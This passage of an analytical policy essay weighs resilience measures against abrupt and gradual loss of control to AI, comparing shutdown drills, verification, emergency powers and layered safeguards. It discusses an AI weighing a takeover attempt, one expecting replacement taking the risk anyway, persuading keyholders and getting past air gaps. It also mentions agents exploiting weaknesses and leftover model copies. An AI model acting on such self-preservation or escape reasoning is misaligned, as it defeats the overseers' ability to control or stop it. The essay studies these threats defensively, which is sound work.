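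This reasoning is persuasive, but nobody has tested it on real leaders, who may fear being blamed for a false alarm more than they fear its economic cost. The June 2026 order to Anthropic only weakly supports the argument. It affected just two models, and customers could presumably switch to others, but officials may have had political reasons to act. Gruetzemacher notes that the argument doesn't apply to circuit breakers, which trip without anyone's permission.

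He also thinks resilience could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because it would be less sure of succeeding. This works only if the system weighs its chances and believes that people would carry out their threats. He acknowledges that a system that expected its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway. Deterrence is also irrelevant to gradual erosion, in which there may be no adversary.

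Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable because it doesn't require anyone to slow AI development. That is probably true of food stocks and backup power. But he concedes that a full list of dangerous conditions would need constant revision and significant resources, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work.

### Jackson's case for endurance

Jackson's RAND paper, published in July 2026, gives governments a reason to pay for resilience even if they don't fear losing control of AI. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". In complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, so some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents a regular feature of economic life, most of them far smaller than a national catastrophe.

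He compares competition in AI to a sprint followed by a marathon. The sprint is the race to build a much more advanced AI. In the marathon, countries collect the benefits of AI every year and pay for its accidents, and the country that keeps the most wins. In his example, a country that lost the sprint eventually overtakes the one that won it because its accidents cost 5% less.

This matters more when accidents do more damage. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, the winner of the sprint starts five years earlier, and the runner-up loses 5% less to accidents. If the winner loses 90 a year to accidents, it keeps 10 a year while the runner-up keeps 14.5, so the runner-up's total moves ahead about 16 years after the winner started. If the winner loses only 10 a year, the runner-up gains on it by just 0.5 a year, and catching up would take about 900 years. Jackson's argument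 is therefore strong if accidents consume most of the benefits of AI, but otherwise resilience is ordinary insurance against accidents.

He deliberately leaves out extreme scenarios such as human extinction, and he ignores how benefits and costs are distributed within a country. His paper therefore doesn't show that resilience would be enough to prevent a permanent loss of control, but it does show that a finance minister who considers such a loss far-fetched could still support many of the same measures. Most of these measures also work when nobody knows who or what caused an incident, which would have helped the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

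Frelinger and Mueller's RAND strategy would prioritise avoiding disaster on the way to advanced AI, whatever course its development takes. Jackson presents his longer-term proposal as a companion to this strategy.

### Can hardening work against a superintelligence?

Gruetzemacher's first kind of resilience assumes that some safeguards would hold against an AI far more capable than people. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that this is feasible, because a superintelligence would still be limited by physics and computation.

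Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange messages that an AI called AIvan tries to read. When AIvan learns to find stored keys, they move the keys offline. As its abilities grow, they shield their equipment and adopt stronger encryption. If AIvan can invent new physics, they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Without the key, AIvan can't recover the message, however intelligent it is. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer to slow the attacker and make it more likely that somebody notices, though they don't expect perfect protection.

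The obvious weakness is that an AI could persuade the people who hold the keys. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain, and that requiring several people to agree makes it harder. If an AI had an independent 20% chance of persuading each of three keyholders, it would have a 0.8% chance of persuading all three. But an argument or threat that works on one keyholder may work on the others. And an AI that could try 100 sites with the same protection would have about a 55% chance of getting into at least one.

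Encryption can protect a message, but a superintelligence might not need to read it. It could pay people to act for it, turn ordinary machinery into weapons or invent something nobody had thought to guard against. Defenders would have to secure power stations, laboratories, water systems and weapons around the world, perhaps taking years, and a fast takeover might begin before they finished. Human attackers have already breached air gaps, which keep computers physically separate from the internet, as in the Stuxnet attack.

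Relying on hardening to protect against a superintelligence with wide access to the world would therefore be unwise, but hardening looks much more promising against less capable systems. Fixing ordinary weaknesses like those OpenAI's agents exploited is worthwhile whoever is right about superintelligence, because the same fixes stop human criminals.

### Checking what other countries are doing

International verification would make a halt easier to accept, because each government could see whether its rivals had stopped too. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about another country's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Inspections could give governments better information and a less dangerous way to act on it. They would also help governments manage an incident that crossed borders. Gruetzemacher leaves international coordination out of his framework, but admits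 that a country would have to cooperate with others or violate their sovereignty to contain a widely spread AI system.

Some technical cooperation already seems possible. People from Beijing and Cambridge led the World Internet Conference report, and its contributors included people from Alibaba, Huawei and the European organisation SaferAI. It calls for coordinated verification so that people can check, compare and track safety commitments over time. But it does not represent any government's position, and it leaves out military AI, the area states would be least willing to open to inspection.

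Verification helps less against gradual erosion. Countries could in principle agree to limit delegation to AI and inspect each other's compliance, so that nobody lost business by keeping the limits, but inspectors can count chips in a building much more easily than they can tell who makes the decisions in a ministry.

Verification would fail if a state hid a project or found a way to train dangerous models with fewer chips. It could also let inspectors steal secrets. *Beyond Training* cites Vermeer's conclusion that earlier efforts to govern nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering each offer lessons for AI, but that none is a complete template.

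### When one protection weakens another

The two pictures conflict most clearly over central emergency powers. In an abrupt loss of control, a minister who can stop every frontier model with one order saves time. But the same power becomes more dangerous as people grow dependent on AI. If a newspaper or an opposition party could no longer work without AI, the government could silence it by switching off its systems. Robots that need regular permission to run raise a similar problem, because whoever issues the permissions controls all the robots.

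Short time limits and court review reduce this danger. Gruetzemacher's standard for recovery also reduces it. He would judge a recovery partly by whether people keep their options open, so he would consider one that restores the power grid but concentrates political power inadequate.

To catch an abrupt loss of control early, a government wants to hear about every suspicious event, but constant warnings make people stop listening. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the burden of alerts may grow along with AI. Suppose an office receives 2,000 near-miss reports a year, of which ten need action the same day. If every report wakes the duty officer, 199 out of 200 calls are unnecessary. Sending most reports to analysts who look for patterns every few months would protect the officer's attention and make slow trends easier to see.

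Resilience can speed up the gradual loss of control. Jackson recommends it partly because it would help a country adopt AI on a large scale and keep racing towards more advanced systems, which people who worry about gradual loss of control would see as a drawback. A hospital with good backups may feel safe enough to hand over more work to AI, and then let the backups decay. Governments could prevent this by allowing essential services to delegate more only after they pass a test of running without AI.

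### How the investments compare

The ratings assume that each investment is reasonably well designed. Where the basis is mixed, some of the benefits are supported by evidence and others only by argument.

| Investment | Abrupt loss | Gradual erosion | Overall | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and institutions able to work without AI | Makes a shutdown bearable | Keeps delegation reversible | Strong in both | Mixed |
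| Shutdown drills that include customers | Show whether every copy stops | Reveal dependence | Strong in both | Mixed |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | Warns others | Reveals failed fallbacks | Strong in both, if the definition is broad | Mixed |
| Outside access to internal models | Exposes hidden dangers | Tracks the automation of AI research | Strong in both, if the company doesn't set the terms | Mostly evidence |
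| Security of model weights | Keeps copies within reach | Almost nothing | Strong in one | Mixed |
| Food, medicines and backup power | Make containment survivable | Little | Strong in one | Mostly argument |
| Hardware limits on robots and power stations | May keep recovery possible | Little | Strong in one | Argument |
| International verification | Makes a joint halt credible | Little, since delegation is hard to inspect | Strong in one | Argument |
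| Central emergency powers | Save time | Concentrate control | In conflict | Mostly argument |
| Frequent alarms | Catch more threats | Dull attention | In conflict | Mixed |

The evidence is strongest for outside access and early reports, because the incidents of 2026 showed what companies and governments miss without them. But that evidence covers only a few months and comes mostly from two companies. Studies of doctors and programmers give moderate evidence that reliance on AI can weaken skills, which supports keeping staff who can work without it. The claim that such staff would make leaders readier to order a shutdown still rests only on argument. OpenAI's search for leftover copies supports drills for developers, but nobody seems to have tried a large drill with customers.

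Because the evidence is so thin, it makes sense to begin with measures that would be useful even if the arguments about AI were wrong. A hospital that has practised working without AI is better prepared for ransomware or a power cut. Emergency food is useful after a storm, and Jackson points out that stronger biosecurity would help against natural diseases as well as any created with AI. Hardware permissions for robots have fewer other uses and could do harm if abused, so governments should test them on a small scale before requiring them everywhere.
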